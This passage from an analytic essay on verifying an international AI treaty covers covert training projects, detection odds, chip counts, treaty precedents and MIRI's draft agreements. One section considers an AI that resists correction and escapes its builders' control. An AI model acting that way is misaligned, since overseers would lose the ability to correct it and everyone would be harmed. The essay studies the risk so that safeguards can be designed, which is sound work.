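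| Breakout takes | Discovered before it ends | Discovered in time for a one-month response | Discovered in time for a two-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 months | 59% | 49% | 36% |
| 6 months | 74% | 67% | 59% |
| 12 months | 93% | 91% | 89% |

How much a strict standard helps depends on the length of the breakout. Suppose the monthly chance of discovery is 20 per cent under the strict standard and 5 per cent under a lax one, and that a response still takes two months. For a six-month breakout, the strict standard raises the chance of stopping the project from 19 to 59 per cent. For a five-year breakout it adds little, because even the lax standard would succeed 95 per cent of the time. For a two-month breakout it adds nothing, because the response would come too late, and the parties would do better to prepare a faster response than to hire more inspectors.

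These figures assume that every secret project is equally easy to find. If half of them had a 40 per cent chance of discovery each month and the other half had none, the average would still be 20 per cent at the start, but inspectors would find only 44 per cent of projects in the first four months instead of 59.

Nuclear inspectors work to a comparable target. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives it as about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. With a 20 per cent chance of detection each month, inspectors would need more than ten months to reach it. The paper's formula for the risk of a secret nuclear programme multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of missing each one. It has no term for response time, so a discovery counts as a success however late it comes. That would be a serious omission for AI. Daley (2026),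 in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a regime which finds a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

Without such preparation, the response could easily take longer than two months. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar from 1983 until the Soviets admitted the violation in 1989, even though satellites could photograph the building.

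### How large and how fast a secret project could be

Breakout time depends heavily on how many chips the cheat controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) derives a rough upper bound on that number from production figures. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and they could probably trace much of the remainder. That leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A single hidden cluster would almost certainly be much smaller. According to the paper, a facility equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal but can't be ruled out. In a post on covert projects, a member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out.

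MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP takes 11,680 H100 chip-days. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, within the range of Epoch AI's speculative estimates for leading models of 2025, would take about four months with 10,000 H100s and about twelve days with 100,000. But most of a developer's computation goes into experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. A secret project that divided its computation the same way would need more than three years with 10,000 chips, or about four months with 100,000.

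For any plausible response time, some of those durations are shorter and others are longer. A project that could rely on published methods would need fewer experiments, while one that had to discover something new might need more. Nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP, or any other figure, would be enough for a decisive capability. Still, the arithmetic suggests that limiting the size of hidden clusters is very useful even if inspectors cannot find the smallest ones, because a smaller cluster takes longer to do the same work and so leaves more time to find it. Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and a project at that scale would probably be slow enough for their methods to matter.

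### Why a short lead might be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the leader in AI will eventually pass a point after which it can keep its lead indefinitely, or even widen it. The paper cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress became explosive, because a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He also expects the resulting military advantage to overcome nuclear deterrents.

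The mechanism behind this claim is AI that speeds up AI research. A better model helps its developer find more efficient training methods, which produce a still better model, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. This kind of progress would let a secret project get far ahead even though it can't openly hire staff or buy hardware. Cunningham and colleagues note that even a small difference in technical skill between developers could then lead to a large difference in power.

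A second reason is that a trained model is a file that can be copied. A government that discovers an illegal enrichment plant can destroy the centrifuges, and the cheating state then has to build new ones. If it destroys a data centre after the cheating state has copied the model elsewhere, that state still has the model. But a rival's spies may also steal the file, which can shorten the cheating state's lead.

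*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed security device on AI chips that would either report how the chips are used or refuse to run forbidden computations. An agreement that relies on reporting alone leaves every party physically able to break the rules. Aarne and Petrie conclude that such an agreement would become "unstable and dangerous" if key states believed that a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage before the others could respond. With monitoring close to real time, a violator would have to gain that advantage within perhaps hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

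This reassurance applies to chips that carry the device. At a hidden site without it, discovery may take months, so the question is whether a breakout could be completed in that time. Completing one within a few hours would be very hard, but much less so within half a year.

Aarne and Petrie also calculate when a state would choose to cheat. They assign a value of 1 to the existing balance of power, a larger value, W, to winning an AI race, and 0 to losing the race or to a catastrophe that harms both sides. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth W(1 - d)w. The agreement is stable as long as this is below 1. With W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, it is stable until w reaches 0.74. Quick detection keeps w near one half, because the other side soon joins the race. If a secret head start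 raised w to 0.9, cheating would be worth about 1.2, and a government that followed this calculation would cheat.

The result is sensitive to how much a government wants to win. If W is 2, the agreement fails once w exceeds 0.56. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe for everyone, which makes racing look less attractive than it probably is.

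### How long leads have lasted

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead in AI. A very advanced AI might be able to defeat a rival that has only today's systems but not one that is a single step behind, so a state gains little from reaching the highest level of capability if its opponent is at the level just below. The paper adds that military strength may continue to depend mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which take time to build.

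Public evidence from 2026 suggests that rivals catch up in months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Since January 2026, the open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months.

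Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter more to a military rival than the general score. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. With that correction, a four-month lag would become nearly eight months. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses human votes on pairs of answers, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

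*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues from such evidence that advocates of an unregulated race are wrong to assume a temporary lead will become permanent. It says AI spreads too quickly for that, largely because the computation needed for a given result keeps falling. The same reasoning would apply to a party that cheated on an agreement, since its secret model would be ahead only until others caught up through ordinary progress.

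But the open-weight lag is a poor guide to a secret state project. Companies that are behind can read the leaders' papers, use their products, hire their staff and train on as many chips as they can afford. A secret project would publish and sell nothing, and its rivals would be keeping to an agreement that restricts their own training. They might not even know they were behind. The lag also measures only how long followers take to reach a given score, which is little help in judging what a leader could do in that time. Four months is a short time to build an army of drones, but it might be plenty for an AI that could disable another country's networks.

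The evidence therefore counts against the idea that any lead in AI is permanent, but it does not settle whether a lead would last if those behind had stopped trying to catch up.

### Whether AI research is already feeding on itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the research loop is to sustaining itself. They multiplied three quantities, each measuring how strongly one part of the loop responds to another.

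- The first is how much extra research effort increases algorithmic progress. They estimate it at about 1, since both have grown roughly threefold a year.
- The second is how much better AI increases research effort. They call it the hardest to measure.
- The third is how much algorithmic progress improves AI. They put it at about 6.5 points on the ECI for each unit of growth in efficiency on a logarithmic scale.

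Progress can accelerate by itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires the missing quantity to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

They roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using the company's models. Those engineers used models about 16 points above the one Anthropic had released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same range.

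Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. A twofold gain, for instance, would mean about 4 per cent a point. They also think the value is rising, so the recent value could be much higher than an average over more than a year. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

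The developers' other measures point in the same direction, though none tracks research progress directly. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In tests of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. More lines may just mean longer code, and computation is an expense as well as a sign of usefulness. The companies also chose which figures to publish.

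The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, with coding now faster, human review limits the company's pace. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely and sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps improving while people still set the direction. A secret project might review less and accept more errors to move faster, but it would have far fewer chips for experiments than a large company. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of chips among the main obstacles to a runaway acceleration. A government cannot determine from companies' public figures which effect would be stronger.

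A government might also fail to see a dangerous acceleration begin. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. In the model, a developer can cross this threshold before its progress looks unusually fast, and progress can also be rapid below the threshold. Parties that start with a lax standard and rely on measures of speed to decide when to tighten it may therefore act too late.

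Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to come sooner in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than in messier ones. An advantage confined to software would be most dangerous in cyber operations. Factories, armies and supply lines would change more slowly, which would give the other parties more time to react there.

### What the others could do about a lead

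If the other parties discover the breakout after the cheat already has its model, they could still try to catch up, and they could restart at once if they had kept their chips and research teams. Aarne and Petrie count this in favour of agreements based on reporting, because a victim of cheating can abandon the rules as soon as it finds out. Chips that block forbidden computations are harder to misuse, but if one state found a way around the restriction, its rivals' chips would still restrict them while it pulled ahead. A measure that makes cheating less likely can thus make recovery slower. Recovery would be hardest for a state that had dismantled its chips.

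Catching up also carries a danger. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement based on reporting could unravel suddenly, because every party would have many chips ready to run the methods the agreement had banned.

The other parties could use sabotage and coercion without having comparable AI. MIRI proposes responses ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. Destroying chips would not erase a copied model, but the cheat needs chips to run that model on a large scale and to train a better one. The other parties would have to know where the chips are and be willing to risk war with a state that might have nuclear weapons. MIRI expects leaders to take that risk if they believe superintelligence threatens everyone's survival. Leaders who fear only losing relative power might hesitate.

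How long coercion remains possible depends on what the secret model can do without new physical equipment. If turning an AI advantage into power requires new missiles or fleets of drones, rivals will see the build-up and can threaten to stop it. Aarne and Petrie think such equipment may be necessary, but they point to possible exceptions, including cyber operations, superior strategy and very effective persuasion, which might let a state gain the upper hand without a visible build-up.

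The parties would also have to judge how far ahead the cheat was. A MIRI post describes the fear that, after a halt, governments would be "flying blind" about what a secret project could achieve. One proposed remedy is a closely supervised project that uses as many chips as the cheat could plausibly have, to show how far the cheat could get. The post leaves open whether this is a good idea. Such a project would resemble ordinary security testing, but it might itself create the dangerous system.

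### A large violation that was not decisive

States have kept large treaty violations secret before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year but could not prove them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the programme in 1992.

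The case is discouraging about the chances of detection. The convention had no inspections, so it was about as lax as a treaty can be, and seventeen years passed between the signing and the defection. If that wait was typical, the chance of discovery was around half a per cent a month, or about 3 per cent over a six-month breakout. However, one case is very weak evidence for a rate, and biological weapons programmes are unusually hard to detect. Daley points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, whereas a large computing cluster has conspicuous needs for power and cooling.

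The Soviet Union had all the time it wanted to cheat, but its covert biological weapons program gave it no decisive advantage and did not upset the balance of power. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not need to rebuild them, because a biological attack would have risked nuclear retaliation.

The Soviet case may be a misleading guide to AI. A state with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from another means of mass killing, and a stock of anthrax does not help its owner invent a better weapon the next year. AI might help its owner develop better AI, and it might weaken the nuclear deterrent that made the Soviet violation tolerable. A biological weapon also does nothing for its owner until someone threatens to use it, while a government could draw economic and intelligence benefits from a secret AI every day. The case is a good reason to doubt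 that every large, secret violation is decisive, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI breakout would be.

### When the AI itself is out of control

Besides giving one state power over the others, a covert breakout could end with the builders losing control of the AI. In the extreme case, a system able to resist correction would pursue its own ends against everyone, including the state that made it. Such a loss would be irreversible whoever built the system, and whether or not they were ahead of their rivals. Evidence that rivals catch up within months does not reduce this danger, because a second uncontrolled AI would not repair the damage done by the first.

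In Aarne and Petrie's calculation, the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides makes cheating less attractive. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe exceeds one third, no advantage in the race would justify cheating. This risk deters only governments that recognise it. A government that believes its own scientists can control the system will focus on the gains from winning and discount the danger, and a secret project has few outside critics to correct that belief.

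The timing condition still applies to verification, but the deadline may come earlier. The other parties have to stop the project before it creates a system that its builders cannot control, which could happen before anyone gains a usable military advantage.

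## Whether an overly strict standard can be undone

In the two-period model, parties that learn a strict standard is unnecessary always relax it on time and without further loss. Real parties might keep it long after they stop needing it. Even if they relaxed it promptly, some harm would remain, such as secrets leaked to a rival or damage from an attack launched over a false accusation.

### How much stickiness would matter

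The stickiness of a standard, s, is the chance that it stays in force after the parties learn that it is too strict. Without stickiness, a strict start has an expected loss of 1.1. There is a 0.9 probability that the parties learn they could relax the standard, and they lose another 1 if they then fail to do so, so stickiness raises the expected loss to 1.1 + 0.9s. The expected loss from a lax start is still 0.02H + 0.08, so starting strict is better when H exceeds 51 + 45s.

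| Stickiness s | Expected cost of a strict start | Starting strict is better if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always loosened) | 1.10 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 73.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.78 | 85 |
| 1 (never loosened) | 2.00 | 96 |

Whether a strict standard can later be loosened affects which standard a government should start with only when H is between 51 and 96. A government that estimates H at 200 should start strict even if it is sure the standard will never loosen, and one that estimates H at 40 should start lax even if loosening is certain. Within the range, the choice depends on s. At an H of 60, for instance, starting strict is better only if s is below 0.2.

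The upper figure depends on how long an unnecessary standard lasts, and the model has only one period after the parties learn. If ten periods remained, a strict start would be better when H exceeded 60 + 450s, so a standard that never loosened would be worth having only if H exceeded 510. People who fear a permanent inspectorate have a stronger case than it appears in the two-period version. That case would not persuade someone who equates a decisive breakout with human extinction, since that person would also put H far above 510.

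A lax standard can also be hard to change. Suppose attempts to tighten or loosen the standard each fail half the time. Parties that start lax will then sometimes learn that cheating is decisive, fail to agree to tighten, and run the 20 per cent risk of a breakout again. The threshold for starting strict is then about 54, only slightly above the original 51, and it would be about 56 if the standard could never be changed. The difficulty of changing a standard is therefore a reason against starting strict mainly where strict standards are harder to loosen than lax ones are to tighten.

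### What keeps a strict standard in place

Any party whose consent is needed to loosen a standard can refuse or demand something in return. It may do so even if it agrees the standard is too strict, because the inspections burden its rival more than itself or give it information it values for other reasons.

Something like this happened with telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Under START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow signed in 1991, the two sides exchanged data from almost all their tests, partly to verify limits on the weight that the missiles could carry. As Woolf recounts, the New START treaty of 2010 had no such limits, and Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, said that the United States did not need telemetry to verify Russian compliance. But American intelligence agencies had found the data useful, and the two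 governments kept an exchange covering up to five launches a year. An Arms Control Association brief on the treaty argued that gathering more security information is not by itself a sufficient reason to include a verification measure, but governments sometimes include one for that reason anyway.

Inspectorates and firms may resist loosening too. An agency loses staff and budget when inspections shrink, and companies that sell monitoring equipment lose customers. A large AI developer that has already paid for compliance may like a rule that a smaller competitor cannot afford. Inspectors themselves could resist less than usual in AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors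 with such alternatives have less reason to defend an unnecessary job. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years, which reduces their stake in the rules but, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, drives away experienced people.

The hardest obstacle to loosening an overly strict standard may be suspicion of the state that asks. A state that plans to cheat would like lighter inspections, so a request for them is evidence of that plan. Suppose that 5 per cent of states plan to cheat, and that four in five of those would ask for lighter inspections, as would one in five honest states. A request then raises the probability that a state plans to cheat from 5 to about 17 per cent. An honest government that foresees this may not ask. Domestic politics in rival states makes the problem worse. Daley observes that opponents of an agreement benefit if they can present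 every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable, and they could use the same tactic against any proposal to inspect less.

A date or a test in the original agreement avoids some of this, because nobody then has to ask.

### Treaties whose inspections became lighter

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set such a date. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States posted inspectors outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union posted inspectors outside one at Magna in Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. In a speech published by the US government's International Information Programs, an American official said there had been 540 American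 inspections of all kinds over thirteen years.

The ban had no end date, but the factory monitoring did. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reports that the parties agreed in December 2000 on how to end the monitoring at midnight on 31 May 2001, as the treaty required. Russia was complaining at the time that an American target missile, the Hera, violated the treaty, but the monitoring still ended on schedule.

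This is good evidence that a fixed date can end an intrusive measure between rivals, but much weaker evidence that rivals will loosen a standard because they have learned something. The two sides had destroyed the last of their banned missiles by May 1991, but the inspectors stayed at the gates for another ten years. The Americans did not leave Votkinsk even in 2001, because START gave them a separate right to monitor the plant. Russia had a corresponding right in the United States but had not used it, according to the Arms Control Association.

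The replacement of START by New START fits the two-period model better. When the United States negotiated the first treaty, it did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built and worried that it might hide some. Inspectors therefore counted missiles as they left the factory and recorded their serial numbers. By the time the treaty expired in December 2009, Woolf explains, the United States had counted and monitored Russia's missiles for fifteen years and was far less concerned about a hidden stock. Any missiles Moscow had hidden before the treaty began would have been ageing and probably short of maintenance. The strict regime had produced the evidence that made a lighter one acceptable, and the Obama administration cited this experience as one reason the new inspections could be simpler and cheaper.

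New START ended the permanent American presence at Votkinsk. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant so that American satellites could watch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Inspections fell to 18 a year, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that these were equivalent to 28 under START, and they had to cover only 35 sites instead of 70.

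The change had other causes besides learning. The Bush administration had already agreed to end the monitoring at Votkinsk, and when the Obama administration tried to restore it, Russia refused. Russia also resisted sharing telemetry, arguing that it was testing new missiles while the United States was testing only old ones. American critics thought the result too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* objected to the loss of measures for tracking mobile missiles and dismissed the remaining telemetry exchange as symbolic. The Senate still approved the treaty by 71 to 26.

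START's expiry date weakened the critics' position. The treaty's inspections ended when it lapsed, so anyone who wanted to keep them had to win them again in a new negotiation. The expiry also left the two countries without treaty inspections for fourteen months, until New START entered into force in February 2011. Luckily for both, relations were fairly good during that time.

The IAEA loosens its inspections country by country. Some states have accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. In those states, the agency checks declared material and also looks for signs of undeclared nuclear activity. If it concludes that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, it can move to "integrated safeguards", which need fewer routine inspections. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency recently reached that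 conclusion for 74 of the 136 states with an additional protocol in force and was still evaluating the other 62. The agency has to renew the conclusion every year, so it can restore the heavier inspections if doubts arise.

This is the closest existing model for an AI agreement that loosens as the evidence allows, but the state must accept wider access elsewhere in exchange for lighter routine inspections. Its rivals also have no individual veto over the agency's technical finding. It is uncertain how much work the change has saved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) found no evidence that anyone had systematically documented the savings from more efficient safeguards. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017) complained that the agency's annual implementation report no longer shows whether inspectors meet their goals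 for quantity and timeliness under integrated safeguards. When an agency loosens its standard without publishing such results, outsiders have more trouble telling whether the lighter standard is working.

These cases refute the claim that strict verification never loosens. They do not give a value for s, because there are only a few of them and nobody has a full list of the occasions when parties kept a standard they knew was too strict. They also concern a technology that changes slowly. What American inspectors learned about Russian missiles in 1995 was still useful in 2010. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of six to 24 months, which would require revising the inspection rules continuously. Frequent revision creates more opportunities to loosen the rules, but if better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous run, most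 revisions will tighten them.

### Loosening and collapse

Inspections can also end because the agreement breaks down. Russia halted American inspections under New START in August 2022, as the Kyiv Independent reported in *Russia unilaterally halts US inspections of its nukes under New START treaty*. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections ended because relations between the two governments had collapsed over the war in Ukraine, not because the governments had learned that they could do without inspections. Each lost information about the other when it had more reason to want it.

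When an agreement collapses, the parties lose its protection along with the burden of its strict standard. In the two-period model, they would return to a breakout risk of at least 20 per cent per period whether or not cheating was decisive. New START's end is therefore not evidence that parties can undo strictness safely. A strict standard that parties find intolerable and cannot loosen may even make a collapse more likely.

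Expiry dates can also contribute to a collapse. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the main limits on centrifuges would have expired after ten years, and the limits on enrichment levels and the amount of enriched uranium after fifteen. Special monitoring of centrifuge production would have lasted twenty years and monitoring of uranium ore twenty-five. Critics in the United States argued that Iran could wait for the limits to expire, and President Trump cited the expiry dates among his reasons for leaving the deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits and cut back the inspectors' access. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The monitoring provisions never came near their end dates, so we can't tell from this deal whether they would have ended peacefully.

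The INF inspections and the Iran deal both had end dates, but the INF inspections ended after the parties had destroyed the banned missiles, while Iran would have kept its nuclear industry and faced fewer limits on it each decade. An AI agreement that left many chips in working order would be more like the Iran deal, so a date alone would be a poor reason to relax the verification standard. The parties could instead combine a review date with conditions, for example that inspectors had found no undeclared cluster above a certain size for five years and that joint experiments had shown smaller clusters to be harmless.

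The parties would still have to decide what happens if they disagree about the result. If the strict standard continues until everyone agrees to loosen it, any one party can keep it in force indefinitely. If it lapses unless everyone agrees to renew it, any one party can end it, even one preparing to cheat.

### Who could loosen MIRI's standard

MIRI published two versions of its draft in 2025, with different answers to this question. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which would usually decide by majority. In the later paper by Scher and colleagues, the council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body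 that runs the inspections.

| Change | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to training ceilings, the size of monitored clusters or the limits on research | Director-General acts alone for 30 days; after that the council must approve, and either government can veto | Director-General acts alone for 30 days; after that a majority of the council must approve |
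| Lasting change to a ceiling or an inspection method | Technical body proposes it; either government can veto | A majority of the council must approve |
| Exception for a safe use | Technical body grants it; either government can veto | Two thirds of the council must approve |
| Amendment to the main text | Both governments must agree | All parties must accept |

Both versions let the Director-General tighten rules quickly. This power applies only where inaction would be a security risk, so it is of little use to someone who wants to relax a rule. It covers one part of the verification standard, how large a cluster must be to require monitoring, but not inspection methods or the number of surprise visits. In the paper, a tighter rule can therefore stand for thirty days before it needs the same consent from Washington and Beijing as a looser one.

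Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as an advantage because it makes their agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". The same requirement would let either of the two governments keep provisions in place despite good evidence that they were too strict. Scher and colleagues also see a danger that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit, and a veto protects against that too.

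An inspection method would be easier to loosen under the book version than under the paper's, because no single state could prevent the change. But amending the main text would be far harder under the book version, because an objection from any one party would stop an amendment, even one the council had recommended. Much of the verification standard consists of technical methods, so the standard is probably harder to change under the paper's version. Exceptions, however, are easier to get under the paper's version, which lets the technical body grant them unless a government objects.

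In most treaties, a party that finds the rules too strict can threaten to leave, which gives the others a reason to compromise. MIRI's drafts take away most of that leverage. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and in that time hand over or disable all its large AI clusters. It remains open to attack if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These rules are meant to stop a state from leaving to race, but they would also discourage a state that wanted only reasonable changes from leaving.

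Both versions provide for a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working, and for official tests of new models to show whether the ceilings need to change. The reviews give the parties a regular chance to loosen the standard without anyone having to ask for one. A favourable test does not automatically loosen the standard in either version.

### What loosening would not restore

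If strict verification does lasting harm worth k, on the same scale as the cost c of 1 per period, parties that start strict always suffer that harm. Parties that start lax suffer it only if they have to tighten later, which happens 8 per cent of the time. Starting strict is then better only when H exceeds 51 + 46k, even if the standard always loosens on schedule. Lasting harm equal to the cost of one period of inspection (k = 1) would raise the threshold to 97, about as much as a standard that never loosened would.

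Inspectors who check a training run may learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do military work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that a main reason arms control is rare is that inspections that reassure a rival also expose secrets. Loosening the standard slows the flow of new information, but the rival keeps what it already has. Daley adds that stored records could become more revealing with time, because future AI systems may draw conclusions from them that nobody can draw today. A training method may be out of date in two years, but the location of a military data centre or a weakness in its power supply could matter for much longer.

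The usual remedy is managed access, under which inspectors see only what they need. The INF inspectors who stayed outside the factory gates worked under an early form of it. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He thinks privacy-preserving checks on AI chips could reduce the problem to one governments have managed before, but these checks still need to be developed. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that nobody has shown the same for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

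In the book version of MIRI's draft, the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. In the paper's version, the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. That would help each country judge the evidence for itself, but managed access would then do little to keep their secrets from each other.

**False alarms.** Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks, one of which involves a real violation. They detect 90 per cent of violations and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks on compliant parties. On average they will raise 0.9 true alarms and about ten false ones, so only about 8 per cent of alarms will be true. When violations are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. If the inspectors raised a false alarm only once in 2,000 checks, the limit worked out earlier for one false alarm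 in ten years, about 64 per cent of alarms would be true.

A wrongly accused state may suffer sanctions or worse before anyone discovers the mistake. Both of MIRI's drafts permit a state with credible evidence of dangerous work to use sabotage or military force as a last resort, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. A government can lift sanctions, but it cannot bring back people killed in an air strike and may not be able to stop a war that follows. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, while UN inspectors were still asking for more time.

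A graduated response reduces this danger. The accuser first asks for an explanation, then inspects, then imposes limited penalties such as the loss of market access, and considers force only if the evidence keeps getting stronger. Suppose the inspectors follow every alarm with a second check that is just as accurate and independent of the first. About 89 per cent of the alarms it confirms will be true, but the inspectors will confirm only 81 per cent of real violations instead of 90. If the two checks share a weakness, such as reliance on the same faulty power readings, the second check will help much less.

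The second check also takes time. In the earlier example with a two-month response, one more month for confirmation would cut the chance of stopping a six-month breakout from 59 to 49 per cent, and of stopping a four-month breakout from 36 to 20 per cent. Graduated response therefore works well against slow projects, but if a breakout might take only weeks, governments will be tempted to act on the first alarm.

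MIRI's drafts try to shorten the process. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the paper, however, that decision needs the consent of every council member. If the United States suspected a Chinese site, China could block the inspection that might clear it, and Washington would have to decide using its own intelligence. The majority vote in the book version would avoid this deadlock.

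False alarms can also make a standard harder to relax. Parties are unlikely to loosen inspections after a year with ten alarms, even if nine or all ten were mistakes.

If strict verification postpones a useful medicine by two years, loosening the standard later will not help those who died in the meantime. The model already counts this kind of loss in the cost per period. The loss lasts longer if research cannot catch up, because every later discovery then also arrives two years late.

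Much of this loss comes from the rule itself, whatever the level of inspection. Verification adds delay while inspectors approve a run, and it can stop permitted work altogether. The book version requires AI chips to be switched off if the agency cannot be sure enough of what they are doing. A state that had broken no rule might therefore lose the use of a hospital's AI system because the inspectors' tools were inadequate.

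Both drafts allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, and both allow people to go on using existing models. These exceptions would preserve much of the benefit that governments can already foresee. They would help less with uses nobody has thought of yet or benefits that depend on more capable general-purpose models. Each exception also gives inspectors more work because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. If cheats can disguise a forbidden training run as an exempt one, generous exceptions will weaken the standard.

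**Concentrated power.** A strict AI inspectorate would know where the world's large computing clusters are and could order a training run to stop. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would also let the inspectorate interview researchers and monitor where some of them worked and lived. Whoever holds these powers may find other uses for them. Loosening the standard might reduce inspections but leave in place the registers, the legal powers, and the practice of keeping chips in a few facilities that a government can easily control.

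Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but reply that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply is strong if strict verification is what prevents superintelligence, but much weaker if cheating turns out not to be decisive, which is the only case where the parties would want to loosen the standard.

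They also propose shared control by several states, narrow legal powers and transparency. In both drafts the Director-General serves four years, can be reappointed once, and can be dismissed by the council. These limits are reasonable protection against an international agency outgrowing its purpose, but they offer less protection against national governments, which would have to pass their own laws to track chips and researchers. The parties could vote to end international inspections and still have no power to make a government give up the surveillance it had introduced at home.

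## Arms control talks that failed over inspection

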